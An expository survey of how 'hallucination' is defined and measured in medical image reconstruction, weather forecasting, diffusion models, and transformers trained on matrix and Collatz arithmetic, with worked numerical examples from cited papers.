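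If the network returns (3, 2) instead, the sum is 5, so we can tell the output is wrong without knowing the truth. Its measured part, (2.5, 2.5), and its null part, (0.5, −0.5), are both wrong.

Bhadra and colleagues compute a separate error map for each part. The measurement map compares the output's measured part with the image recoverable without a prior. The null-space map compares the output's null part with the true one, so it can be computed only in tests where the true image is known. It excludes pixels where the output's null part is zero.

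| Output | Distance from (3, 1) | Measurement map | Null-space map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2.8 | (0, 0) | (−2, 2) |
| (3, 2) | 1.0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (2, 2) | 1.4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The output (3, 2) is closest to the truth, but it is the only one inconsistent with the data. The output (2, 2) is wrong in both pixels but counts as free of hallucination. Bhadra and colleagues designed the definition this way because (2, 2) uses no prior, and they acknowledge that such an image may still have flaws. Leaving blank the part that the data don't determine is about as close as an image model can come to abstaining.

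With real scanners, the boundary between what the data determine and what they leave open depends on noise. Suppose the scanner also recorded one thousandth of the difference between the pixels. In principle that would determine the image, but noise of 0.01 would change the estimated difference by 10. Bhadra and colleagues therefore choose a tolerance for instability and treat anything the data determine too weakly as open.

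They tried the definition on simulated MRI data with about two thirds of the measurements removed. They compared a network trained on 2,500 scans of adult brains, a conventional method that favours images with few abrupt changes in brightness, and an untrained network fitted to each scan separately. In the regions with marked null-space errors, they measured similarity to the true image on a scale where 1 means identical. For adult brains, the trained network had a median of 0.84, compared with 0.71 for the conventional method and 0.73 for the untrained network. For children's brains, scanned on different machines, the medians were 0.75, 0.73 and 0.76, so the trained network lost its advantage. In one child's scan, it also produced false structures that the other methods didn't.

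The conventional method hallucinated too, mostly by smoothing away fine structures. Under this definition, hallucination isn't unique to neural networks, and blur can count as hallucination if a prior causes it.

### How large a hallucination can be

If two objects produce the same measurements, a method that gives one answer per measurement must be wrong about at least one of them. For example, if the measurement is the sum of two numbers, a network that returns (1, 3) for every sum of 4 will be badly wrong when the numbers are (3, 1), even though it is exactly right when they are (1, 3). *The troublesome kernel* (2020) extends this to pairs of images whose differences barely change a scanner's measurements. A method that recovers both images well will be unstable, and for some inputs it will add false features or miss real ones.

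*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on the size of such errors. It calls a reconstruction consistent if passing it through the mathematical model of the scanner reproduces the measurements to within the noise level, ε. It proves that a consistent method can add a false detail only if that detail changes the measurements by at most 2ε. The paper's definition of hallucination also requires the result to look realistic, unlike that of Bhadra and colleagues.

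The size limit is the distance between the two most different realistic images that fit the same data. If brightness can't be negative and there is no noise, the two-pixel images that sum to 4 run from (0, 4) to (4, 0), which are about 5.7 apart. A realistic reconstruction that fits the data can't be further off than that. Whatever a method returns, some possible truth is at least half that distance away, or about 2.8, and the midpoint (2, 2) is never further off than this. Iagaru and colleagues describe choosing a midpoint as abstaining from high accuracy on either candidate, which the MRI network they tested rarely did.

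In another experiment, they trained networks to sharpen reduced images of handwritten digits, leaving out all the 1s, 3s and 4s. Without noise, they saw no hallucinations in the first 100 test images, and even the missing digits came out accurately. No two digits in the collection had exactly the same reduced version, so each input had only one correct answer. Networks trained with noise did hallucinate, in one case turning a 4 into a 9, and more noise made the problem worse.

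They also pasted a cyst into a brain scan, after altering the cyst so that it hardly affected the measurements. The resulting scan looked realistic, but the network's reconstruction showed no cyst. If a patient had such a cyst, the network would miss it. A hallucination can therefore be a missing structure as well as an added one.

### Finding hallucinations in scans

Standard quality scores are poor at detecting hallucinations. *HalluGen* (2025) reports that three common scores rated hallucinated images above slightly blurred images with the correct content. Human judgement isn't dependable either. When two experts marked the hallucinated patches in 50 images, their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

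Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), at the US Food and Drug Administration, compare small patches instead of whole images. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, they check how well each patch of a reconstruction matches the same patch of a reference image made from full data. They compare the two at each level of detail, from coarse to fine, and flag the patch if the match breaks down at too coarse a level. They set the cut-off using hallucinations that experts had marked, or Bhadra and colleagues' maps. One network they tested had turned a single loop of bowel in a CT scan into two.

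That network had 3.7% of its patches flagged on the type of CT image it was trained for and 6.5% on a sharper type. Another network scored better on standard quality measures but had 4.2% and 7.5% of its patches flagged on the same two types. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may explain some of the increase.

For MRI, the patch test used four children's scans, divided into 196 patches. With a third of the data, it flagged 21.9% of patches from a neural network and 21.4% from a conventional smoothing method. The highest rate, 30.6%, came from the standard formula that sets the missing measurements to zero. This formula uses no prior, and Bhadra and colleagues define it as free of hallucination. The test therefore detects several kinds of local damage, and a high rate doesn't show that a model invented anything. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine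 imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) recommends combining measures based on images, whole datasets and clinical tasks.

### Weather that breaks the laws of physics

A weather model outputs numbers for temperature, pressure, humidity and wind across the globe. Nobody knows the true values when the model makes its forecast, but the numbers still have to obey physical laws. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) provides nine tests of whether they do. One checks whether the total mass of dry air stays almost constant during a ten-day forecast, as it should. Another compares winds with pressure, because a deep low-pressure system needs winds circulating around it.

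Every correct answer satisfies such laws, but some wrong answers do too. In the two-pixel example, the wrong answer (1, 3) passes the sum test. A forecast can likewise obey every law and still put the storm over the wrong country.

Ordinary training can make weather forecasts less physically realistic. Kasteleyn and colleagues explain that the usual error measures penalise a misplaced storm twice, once where the storm should have been and once where the model put it. The model therefore scores better by predicting a smooth average of the possible outcomes, which may be weather that never occurs.

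In *PhysXAI*, Mahapatra and Raj (2026) define a "physical hallucination" as a forecast whose error is below the model's median but which violates some physical law more than 95% of the training data do. A forecast whose violation is beyond the 99.9th percentile also counts, regardless of its error. About 5% of the training data exceed the lower threshold themselves, so even a perfect forecast of equally unusual real weather would count as a hallucination. A forecast with a violation between the two thresholds would stop counting as a hallucination if its error rose above the median.

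Forecasters often produce many forecasts to represent the range of possible outcomes. Each forecast describes only one possible outcome, so it isn't clear what would make it false. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that a forecast misrepresents the weather if its values are plausible separately but physically impossible together.

### Samples from between the clusters

Some models generate images from scratch, with no scan to reconstruct. Diffusion models, for example, are trained to remove noise that has been added to data in increasing amounts. They can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new image appears. Because there is no true image to compare the result with, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, count an output as a hallucination if it has zero or negligible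 probability under the real data distribution.

Their simplest experiment used single numbers instead of images. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers in three tight clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so it should practically never occur. When they drew 100 million samples from the model, some fell between the clusters. Training on more data produced fewer of these samples, and moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 made them much rarer in the wider gap. With 25 clusters in a square grid, they appeared only between nearest neighbours.

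The cause is how the network removes noise. At each step it estimates the score, which gives the direction in which the data become more probable. Late in the process, a point at 1.4 should move towards 1 and a point at 1.6 towards 2, so the correct score changes abruptly at 1.5. The network learned a gradual change instead, so some points stay near the middle. When Aithal and colleagues used the exact score in place of the learned one, no samples fell between the clusters. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that deliberately smoothing the learned score produced more hallucinations.

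Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on small pictures that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the generated pictures had two of the same shape. The interpolation took place in the network's internal representation, not between pixel values. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, produced hands with missing or extra fingers. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows the exact distribution of real hands and the link to interpolation is inferred largely by analogy with the shapes.

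They could often detect the bad samples by how much the predicted final result changed late in the process. In the three-cluster experiment, filtering on this removed 95% of hallucinations and kept 98% of valid samples. For hands, it removed 80% of hallucinations and kept 81% of valid samples.

Interpolation isn't always a fault. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) studies the same smoothing as a possible source of these models' creativity. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that users sometimes want a combination that is missing from the training data.

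The definitions for diffusion models and for scans can classify the same output in opposite ways. Suppose every real two-pixel image is either (1, 3) or (3, 1), and the truth is (3, 1). Bhadra and colleagues would call the output (1, 3) a hallucination, but Aithal and colleagues would not, because such images exist. For the output (2, 2), the classifications are reversed.

### When the input fixes the answer

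The input 7 × 8 fully determines the answer, so there is no null part for a prior to fill, and a wrong product can't be a null-space hallucination. Every wrong answer contradicts the input, as (3, 2) does. Bhadra and colleagues say that when the null part is small, an ordinary map of the errors may be enough. For multiplication, such a map would show how far off the answers are and whether the errors follow a pattern.

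Patterns learned in training can still cause errors in such a calculation, because a network may fail to use information that it has. If it in effect used only the leading digits of two long numbers, it would have to fill in the rest of the product from those patterns, much as an MRI network fills in the null part. Better training might fix this, but no training can recover two pixels from their sum alone.

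Checking an answer against the given information is also more informative in arithmetic. The reconstruction (1, 3) is wrong even though it matches everything the scanner measured, whereas only 56 is consistent with the question 7 × 8.

Aithal and colleagues' definition carries over more easily, because we can ask whether an output could be the answer to any question of the same type. Suppose the question asks for the product of two one-digit numbers and the correct answer is 56. Then 55 is a hallucination, because no two one-digit numbers multiply to 55, while 48 is not, because 6 × 8 = 48, even though 48 is much further from 56.

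Inverting certain matrices is an intermediate case. The input fixes the answer, but a change in the input as small as a rounding error can greatly alter the answer. Under Bhadra and colleagues' rule for weakly determined parts, some of the answer would count as undetermined.

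## How wrong are the wrong answers of a network trained on matrices?

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying a matrix by a vector, which is a list of numbers, gives another vector, so we can think of a matrix as stretching and turning vectors. Ordinary software can compute the right answer to most questions about small matrices, so we can easily measure how far off a network's wrong answer is.

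In *Linear algebra with transformers*, Charton (2021) trained transformers on nine matrix problems, from transposition to inversion, and reached accuracies above 90% on all of them with random matrices. A second paper by Charton, from a December 2022 workshop, examines the failures on two of the harder problems, diagonalisation and inversion. The claim that such networks don't hallucinate, in Charton's sense of giving absurd outputs, comes from this second paper.

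### Matrices as tokens

The network reads a matrix as a sequence of tokens. Charton first rounds every entry to three significant digits, so 7.4862 becomes 7.49, and then writes it in one of four ways. The longest uses five tokens, for a sign, three digits and a power of ten. For example, 7.49 is written as +, 7, 4, 9 and 10⁻², because it equals 749 × 10⁻². The shortest uses one token per entry, with a different token for every possible rounded number. The entries of a 5×5 matrix therefore take 125 tokens in the longest form and 25 in the shortest.

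The training examples are random matrices paired with correct results, written in the same tokens. As with Charton's networks for whole numbers, the training objective doesn't reward being close. If the correct digit is 4, guessing 5 is penalised as much as guessing 9. A wrong power of ten is penalised no more than a wrong last digit, though writing 10⁻¹ instead of 10⁻² makes the entry ten times too large. Changing one token can make a correct answer wildly wrong, so we can't assume that errors will be small. One reason to expect small errors anyway is that similar matrices usually have similar answers, so when a network spreads its probability over several digits, they will probably be neighbouring ones.

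To mark an output, Charton converts the tokens back into numbers and computes a relative error for the whole answer. This is the sum of the absolute errors in all the entries, divided by the sum of the absolute values of the correct entries. The answer counts as correct if this error is within the tolerance, usually 5%. A single entry can be far off without making the answer wrong if it is small compared with the others.

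### Right eigenvalues, crooked vectors

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), which points the same way and is three times as long. It leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These two directions are the matrix's eigenvectors, and the stretching factors, 3 and 1, are its eigenvalues. Diagonalising a matrix means finding all its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. A matrix is symmetric if it stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped. By the spectral theorem, such a matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other. By convention, each eigenvector is scaled to length 1.

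For a 5×5 symmetric matrix, the network has to output five eigenvalues and five vectors with five entries each, 30 numbers in total. Charton trained it on examples without giving it the spectral theorem. The network solved 92.0% of the test cases within the 5% tolerance. The eigenvalues were within 1% of the true ones in 99.9% of cases, and the vectors had length 1 in 98.9%.

The network failed in 8.0% of cases but got the eigenvalues wrong in only about 0.1%, so nearly 99% of its failures had the right eigenvalues. By the same reasoning, at least 86% of the failures had vectors of the right length, so the usual fault was that the vectors were not perpendicular.

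A small error of this type is enough to make an answer fail. Suppose that for the matrix above, a network gives the correct eigenvalues and the correct first vector, (0.71, 0.71), but returns (0.8, −0.6) as the second vector instead of (0.71, −0.71). The second vector still has length exactly 1, but its angle with the first is 82 degrees instead of 90. Rebuilding the matrix from these eigenvalues and vectors gives rows of (2.14, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.86), an error of 5.3%.

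Charton measured this fault with the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest to smallest singular value. These values are the most and the least that the matrix can stretch any vector. A matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 leaves the length of every vector unchanged, so its condition number is 1. For the crooked pair in the example it is 1.15. Charton found that a cut-off of 1.045 separated the correct outputs from the wrong ones almost perfectly. With only two vectors, that cut-off would correspond to an angle about 2.5 degrees short of a right angle.

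The pattern also held for less accurate networks. Charton tested a network halfway through its training, which solved 70% of the 5×5 cases, and another trained on 6×6 matrices, which solved 43%. Both got the eigenvalues right in nearly all cases. The second network failed in most cases, so its results are better evidence about wrong answers than any from the 92% network.

But correct eigenvalues are better evidence than correct lengths. Eigenvalues differ from matrix to matrix, so a network can't get them right without using the input. The correct length is always 1, so a network could learn to produce vectors of that length while ignoring the input, and the eigenvectors of a different matrix would pass the same check. Correct lengths therefore show that the network has learned what an answer looks like, but not that a particular wrong answer is related to the input matrix.

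Eigenvectors are also harder to determine than eigenvalues. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1.001) has eigenvectors along the two axes. If both zeros become 0.001, the eigenvectors turn by 32 degrees, while the eigenvalues change by less than 0.002. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, many different perpendicular pairs of vectors are almost equally good answers. A network that outputs one entry at a time may mix entries from several of these pairs, which would produce vectors of about the right length at the wrong angle. This could explain the wrong angles, but Charton did not test it.

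### Two ways to mark an inverse

The inverse of a matrix *M* is the matrix that undoes it. If *M* doubles every vector, its inverse halves every vector. Multiplying a matrix by its inverse gives the identity matrix *I*, which leaves every vector unchanged and has ones along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

We can mark a predicted inverse *P* of a matrix *M* by multiplying it by *M* and checking whether the product is close to the identity, or by comparing *P* with the true inverse. Charton did both for 5×5 matrices with the same 5% tolerance. The network's accuracy was 89.0% by the product test and 98.2% by distance from the true inverse.

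An example with a 2×2 matrix shows how one output can pass one test and fail the other. Let *M* have 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse has 1 and 100 on the diagonal. Suppose the network predicts 5 and 100:

| | First diagonal entry | Second diagonal entry | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True inverse | 1 | 100 | |
| Prediction | 5 | 100 | 4 ÷ 101 = 4% |
| Identity | 1 | 1 | |
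| Prediction × *M* | 5 | 1 | 4 ÷ 2 = 200% |

The prediction is nearly right by the first measure and very wrong by the second. The entry of 100 dominates the first measure, so it makes little difference that the other entry is five times too large. In the product, *M* reduces the large entry to 1 but leaves the error in the small one unchanged.

Which measure is more appropriate depends on what the inverse is for. The matrix *M* turns the vector (1, 1) into (1, 0.01). Using the prediction to undo this gives (5, 1), which is badly wrong for anybody who needs the original vector back. The prediction also fails a test used by Morris Newman, a mathematician at the US National Bureau of Standards. In *How to Determine the Accuracy of the Output of a Matrix Inversion*, Newman (1974) takes the difference *R* between the identity and the product of a matrix and its proposed inverse. He counts the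 proposal as an approximate inverse only if the size of *R* is below 1 by some standard measure. Here *R* multiplies vectors in one direction by −4, so its size is at least 4 by every such measure.

Newman was mainly worried about the opposite mistake, in which the product is almost perfect but the prediction is far from the true inverse. If *M* is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.0001, its inverse has entries 1 and 10,000. A prediction of 1 and 10,100 passes the product test with an error of 0.5%, although one entry is off by 100. But 100 is only 1% of 10,000, so the disagreement disappears when we measure distance relative to the size of the inverse, as Charton does.

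When the task is to solve one set of equations instead of finding a whole inverse, a very wrong answer can still nearly satisfy the equations. Moler (2017), in *What is the Condition Number of a Matrix?*, uses the equations 4.1*x* + 2.8*y* = 4.1 and 9.7*x* + 6.6*y* = 9.7, whose solution is *x* = 1, *y* = 0. Substituting *x* = 0.34, *y* = 0.97 gives 4.11 and 9.7 on the right-hand side, an error of about 0.1%, although the solution is off by 117%. An approximately correct right-hand side is necessary for a good solution but not sufficient.

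Comparing the two scores for Charton's inverses shows that at least 9.2% of the outputs (98.2% minus 89.0%) failed the product test but were within 5% of the true inverse. Since 11.0% failed the product test, at least five out of six of those failures were near misses by the distance measure. The remaining 1.8% of all outputs were more than 5% away from the true inverse, but the distance score doesn't distinguish an error of 6% from one of 600%.

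### Predicting failure from the input

The gap between the two scores depends on the condition number of the matrix to be inverted. If we measure the size of a matrix by the most that it can stretch a vector, then

size(*PM* − *I*) ≤ condition number of *M* × relative distance of *P* from the true inverse

This happens because *PM* − *I* equals (*P* − *M*⁻¹) × *M*, whose size is at most the size of *P* − *M*⁻¹ times the size of *M*. The condition number is the size of *M* times the size of *M*⁻¹, which is 100 in the example with 1 and 0.01. An error of 4% in the prediction can therefore become an error of up to 400% in the product, measured by stretching. In this example it is exactly 400%. The table shows 200% only because Charton's measure divides by the sum of the identity's entries, which is 2.

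Charton found that the network nearly always passed the product test if the input matrix had a condition number below 62, and nearly always failed if it was higher. One can compute the condition number before running the network, and so predict whether it will fail. The cut-off of 1.045 for eigenvectors applies to the network's output, so one can use it only to explain what is wrong with an answer the network has already given.

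Such a network can't abstain, but a system that uses it could reject matrices with a condition number above 62. Using the network would then save little computation, because computing a condition number exactly takes about as much work as inverting the matrix by ordinary methods.

If a matrix has a condition number above 62, we can predict that the network will fail, but not what it will output. A network that returned random digits for every such matrix would fail just as predictably. The failures are therefore not rule-governed errors in the full sense, where a rule gives the wrong answer itself. We know from the second score that most of the wrong answers are close to the true inverse, which keeps them from being absurd.

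### Is the limit a matter of mathematics or of digits?

In the 2021 paper, Charton already linked failures on inversion to high condition numbers, and suggested that this limit applies to every numerical algorithm. This is partly true, because every method that works with rounded numbers makes small errors, which a high condition number can magnify. But the size of the final error also depends on how small those errors are to begin with.

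The University of Illinois' *Condition Numbers*, a page of course notes, gives a rule of thumb for solving equations. If the entries are accurate to *s* digits and the condition number is about 10 to the power *t*, the solution will be accurate to about *s* − *t* digits. A condition number of 62 is about 10 to the power 1.8, so ordinary software, which works with about 16 digits, still gets about 14 right. Entries accurate to three digits give a solution accurate to about 1.2 digits, slightly less than the 1.3 or so that a 5% tolerance requires. Three-digit numbers would therefore be expected to stop meeting that tolerance at a condition number of roughly 62.

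Moler provides a direct test with the matrix from the equations above, which has rows (4.1, 2.8) and (9.7, 6.6). Its condition number is 1,623, about 26 times Charton's cut-off. The exact inverse has rows (−66, 28) and (97, −41), and MATLAB computes it to more than 15 digits. Moler estimates the relative error of a computed inverse by multiplying the number of rows, the rounding error and the condition number. For a 5×5 matrix in ordinary software, this estimate reaches 5% only when the condition number is about 45 trillion.

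Rounding to three digits can make a network fail the product test even if its output matches its training target perfectly. Take the matrix with rows (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), which has a condition number of 199. To six digits, its inverse has 50.2513 on the diagonal and −49.7487 in the other two places. Rounded to three digits, these become 50.3 and −49.7, which are the tokens that a network would learn to produce. The rounded inverse is within 0.1% of the true one, but multiplying it by the original matrix gives 1.097 on the diagonal and 0.097 elsewhere, an error of 19%. If the network wrote −49.8 instead of −49.7, which is very slightly further from the true value, the product error would fall to 0.5%. The number format is therefore probably responsible for some of the network's failures on the product test.

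In Charton's defence, rounding the input removes information that no method can recover. Moler also gives a matrix with rows (4.1, 2.8) and (9.676, 6.608), which has no inverse. Rounding to three digits changes the second row to (9.68, 6.61) and gives the matrix an inverse with entries in the thousands. Software that received only the rounded matrix would compute that inverse precisely, but the result would be meaningless for the original.

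If the number format is the main obstacle, a network that reads and writes unrounded numbers should be more accurate. Sittoni and Tudisco (2025), in *Algebraformer*, object that Charton's tokens limit accuracy to about one part in a hundred. Their 9.5-million-parameter transformer takes each column of a matrix as a list of ordinary numbers, along with the matching number from the right-hand side of the equations. They trained it on equations that describe diffusion, whose matrices have condition numbers around 100,000. Its mean squared error was 0.00024. When they added noise to the test data, it did better than three standard methods.

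This is good evidence that a condition number of 62 is not a barrier for transformers in general. It doesn't show that the network can solve all equations with such a high condition number, because the test problems came from one narrow family. A network that has learned what solutions in that family look like can filter out noise that a general method would magnify, much as an MRI network fills in details that the scan data don't determine. Sittoni and Tudisco also measured only the distance from the true solution, which is the easier test to pass for inverses.

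Transformers are still less precise than ordinary software when they work without tokens. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that their squared error on a related problem, fitting a line or plane to data, stops improving when it is still a million times worse than the computer's own precision. The paper attributes this partly to difficulty with multiplying numbers precisely. So the limit that Charton observed seems to come mainly from the number format and secondarily from the network, with high condition numbers magnifying the errors from both.

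### Do these networks avoid hallucination?

There is strong evidence that the network's wrong inverses are still roughly right, at least for matrices like those in training. Most are within 5% of the true inverse, and the network's ordinary errors and the rounding of its output are enough to explain why they fail the product test.

The evidence for diagonalisation is less direct, because it consists mainly of necessary conditions. Every correct answer has the right eigenvalues and perpendicular vectors of length 1, but some badly wrong answers do too. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), suppose a network returns the eigenvalues 3 and 1 with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). This answer meets all three conditions, but the matrix rebuilt from it has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), an error of 67%.

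Charton's results suggest that the network rarely returns perpendicular vectors that point in the wrong directions. If it often did, a condition number close to 1 would not be such a reliable sign of success. It remains uncertain how far the vectors are from the correct ones when they are not perpendicular. One vector may be 5 degrees off, or it may have nothing to do with the matrix. The lengths and eigenvalues are the same in both cases. "Partly right" is a safer description of these failures than "roughly right", since five of the 30 numbers are correct and the other 25 may or may not be close.

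Whether partly or roughly right answers are useful depends on how they are used. Sittoni and Tudisco used their network inside Newton's method, which finds the lowest point of a function in a series of steps, solving a set of equations at each one. The network's steps were inexact, but each new step started from the current position and could correct earlier errors. The search finished about four times faster than with exact steps. A network that was usually exactly right but otherwise absurd might have been much less useful here.

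### Matrices unlike the training data

A network is most likely to give absurd answers when the input is unlike anything it saw in training. Charton tested this by changing the distribution of the matrices' eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix whose entries are independent random numbers centred on zero is called a Wigner matrix, and its eigenvalues fall on both sides of zero. Networks trained on Wigner matrices did not generalise to matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive. Networks trained on matrices with Laplace-distributed eigenvalues, which cluster around the middle but include some extreme values, handled both types.

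For these unfamiliar matrices, both of Charton's papers report only accuracy, not how many of the wrong answers had eigenvalues close to the true ones or vectors of length 1. Given a matrix with positive eigenvalues, a network trained on Wigner matrices might return eigenvalues that are all 10% too low, or it might return negative ones, which are typical of its training data but impossible for that matrix. Both answers would count as failures. The claim that wrong answers stay roughly right therefore rests on results for matrices of the type that the network was trained on.

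Charton took the success of the Laplace-trained networks as evidence that transformers do more than interpolate between memorised examples. A later paper, *Understanding and Relaxing the Limitations of Transformers for Linear Algebra*, disagrees. It finds "striking failure modes" in existing methods, with especially poor results on other types and sizes of matrix, and concludes that the networks work as "statistical interpolators" rather than discovering general algorithms. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because both papers find that the choice of training matrices matters. The later paper improves its results partly by training on matrices with more varied structure, though it also changes how the network reads a matrix and makes it apply the same layers repeatedly.

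Some transformers do seem to run a general algorithm. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) describes a simplified transformer trained to fill in a hidden block of a matrix, using matrices with condition numbers of about 1,000. The researchers grouped similar parameters and removed the smallest ones, which reduced the trained network to an explicit rule that improves the answer a little at each layer.

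In *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to solve sets of equations and followed one matrix through its layers. The network lowered the matrix's condition number layer by layer, which makes the equations easier to solve accurately. They turned this new method into a separate algorithm, RAPID, which has no learned parts, and proved that an idealised version can bring the condition number down to any fixed target above 1.

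If a network works this way, we would expect its wrong answers to be near misses, because stopping a step-by-step method early usually leaves an answer close to the correct one. We would also expect errors to grow gradually as the matrices become harder, with no sudden change at the edge of the training data. But these networks compute with numbers directly, while Charton's networks write out digits one token at a time, so they may not fail in the same way.

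## Are the mistakes of a network trained on whole-number arithmetic random?

Two matrices that differ only slightly usually have similar inverses, which is one reason a network's wrong inverses may stay close to the right ones. Many calculations with whole numbers lack this property. For example, the long Collatz step turns 51 into 29, 53 into 5 and 55 into 47, so a network that treated 53 like 51 or 55 would be badly wrong.

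In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained small transformers on this calculation and studied their wrong answers. They report that hallucination, meaning random and irrelevant output, "almost never happens". Charton used the word in the same sense in his work on matrices.

### Two loops of varying length

The Collatz sequence is a chain of whole numbers that follows two instructions. If a number is even, halve it. If it is odd, multiply it by 3, add 1 and halve the result. A long Collatz step starts from an odd number *n*, repeats the instruction for odd numbers until it reaches an even number, and then keeps halving until it reaches an odd one. The length of the first loop is *k*, and the number of halvings in the second is *k′*. For 53, the chain is

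53 → 80 → 40 → 20 → 10 → 5

The instruction for odd numbers applies once and four halvings follow, so *k* = 1, *k′* = 4 and the result is 5. In general,

result = ((3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′

The arithmetic is easy once the two lengths, *k* and *k′*, are known, but both vary with the input. Half of all odd numbers have *k* = 1, a quarter have *k* = 2, and so on. The same proportions hold for *k′*, whatever *k* is.

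Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57. The base is the number of different digits used to write numbers. In base 24, for instance, 53 has the digits 2 and 5, because it equals 2 × 24 + 5. Each network learned from about 300 million random odd numbers below a trillion, paired with the correct results. The test used another 100,000 random numbers, and only exact answers counted as correct. The best networks, in bases 16, 24 and 32, were right 99.7% of the time. The base 11 network was right 37% of the time, and the base 3 network 25%.

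### Learning one binary ending at a time

Accuracy didn't rise smoothly during training. It jumped between fixed levels, which were the same in every base, and many networks finished on one of them. Charton and Narayanan traced each jump to a group of inputs that share the same last digits in binary (base 2):

| Binary endings learned | Loop lengths (*k*, *k′*) | Accuracy so far | Bases that stopped there |
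|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | (1, 1) | 25% | 3 |
| 1011 | (2, 1) | 37.5% | 11 |
| 1101, 00111 | (1, 2), (3, 1) | 56.25% | 5, 13, 19 and others |
| 00101, 10011, 101111 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 71.9% | 21, 27 and others |

A network is right on nearly all inputs in the groups it has learned and wrong on nearly all the rest. The base-11 network, for example, was right on at least 96.6% of the inputs in its learned groups and on less than 1% of the others.

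The endings determine the loop lengths. The number of 1s at the end of the binary form is *k*. If *k* = 1, then *k′* is one less than the number of digits, counting from the right, that match the pattern …010101 before the first difference. The binary form of 53 is 110101, which matches the pattern for five digits, so *k′* = 4. Charton and Narayanan proved that a similar pattern exists for every *k*.

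This explains why even bases did better, since the last digit in an even base shows whether a number is odd or even. In base 32, it gives the last five binary digits. It is less clear how the odd-base networks detect binary endings. When Charton and Narayanan trained networks only to convert numbers from an odd base into base 2, 8, 24 or 32, they were right less than 0.2% of the time. The error patterns therefore describe the networks' outputs but don't show how the networks compute them.

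Different networks also tend to fail on the same inputs. The base-15 and base-17 networks, each about 81% accurate, were either both right or both wrong on 98% of the test numbers. Their failures depend much more on the input than on chance differences between training runs.

### Right loops, wrong digits

The base-24 network made 243 errors in 100,000 tests. Of these, 111 (46%) were within 0.1% of the correct value, 204 (84%) were within 1% and 225 (93%) were within 3%. They came mostly from inputs with long loops, and the network failed every time *k* was 11 or more. In one case, the two answers had these base-24 digits:

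| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 21 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Output | 4 | 21 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 1 |

Eight of the ten digits match, and the output is off by about one part in nine million. This example is better than most of the network's wrong answers, which averaged 9.4 digits, with 4.5 correct, usually about two at each end.

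The matching final digits are good evidence that the answers aren't random, because an answer of the right size can still end in any digit. Correct results are always odd and never divisible by 3, which leaves eight possible last digits in base 24. A network that had learned only these two rules would match the last digit about one time in eight.

These errors don't fit the paper's main explanation, which is that the networks do the correct arithmetic with the wrong loop lengths. A wrong length would typically change the answer by a factor such as 2 or 2/3, so when an answer is within 1% of the truth, the network almost certainly used the right lengths and got some digits wrong. No one has shown that these near misses follow a rule. Charton and Narayanan give none for which digits go wrong, and networks that use different bases give different wrong answers to the same input.

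### Exactly twice too large

Networks in odd bases fail more often, and in nearly the opposite way. Every correct result is odd, but between 85% and 90% of their wrong answers are even, compared with about half if they were guessing between odd and even. In most odd bases, around 70% of the wrong answers are exactly the correct answer multiplied by a small power of two, such as 2, 4 or 8.

The base-27 network, which was right 71% of the time, shows where these errors come from. It handles *k′* up to 3 when *k* = 1, up to 2 when *k* = 2, and only *k′* = 1 when *k* is 3 or 4. If *k′* is larger than the limit for that *k*, the network uses the limit instead. Applied to 53, which needs four halvings, the rule stops after three and returns 10 instead of 5. With six halvings needed, the answer would be eight times too large. (The number 53 only illustrates the rule, since most of the test numbers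 had twelve digits.)

The answer 10 is off by 100%, and it is even when it should be odd, so it is not a near miss by any reasonable tolerance. But the error follows a rule, because anyone who knows the network's limits can predict it exactly before running the network. Whether an error is close to the correct answer is therefore a separate question from whether it can be explained. Most of the base-24 network's errors are close but have not yet been explained, while most of the base-27 network's errors can be explained but are not close.

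The rule also predicts how often such errors occur. Inputs that exceed the base-27 limits make up 21.9% of all odd numbers, and in the test 21.6% of answers were wrong by an exact power of two. In base 3, only 33% of errors are of this type, an unusually low share that the rule also predicts. That network has learned only *k* = *k′* = 1, so it is wrong on three quarters of inputs, and a third of those have *k* = 1 with a larger *k′*.

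Halving any even output until it becomes odd can repair the power-of-two errors, because the correct result is always odd. This turns 10 into 5, and would raise the base-27 network's accuracy from 71% to 93% without further training. No comparable repair exists for the base-24 network, even though its wrong answers are much closer to the correct results.

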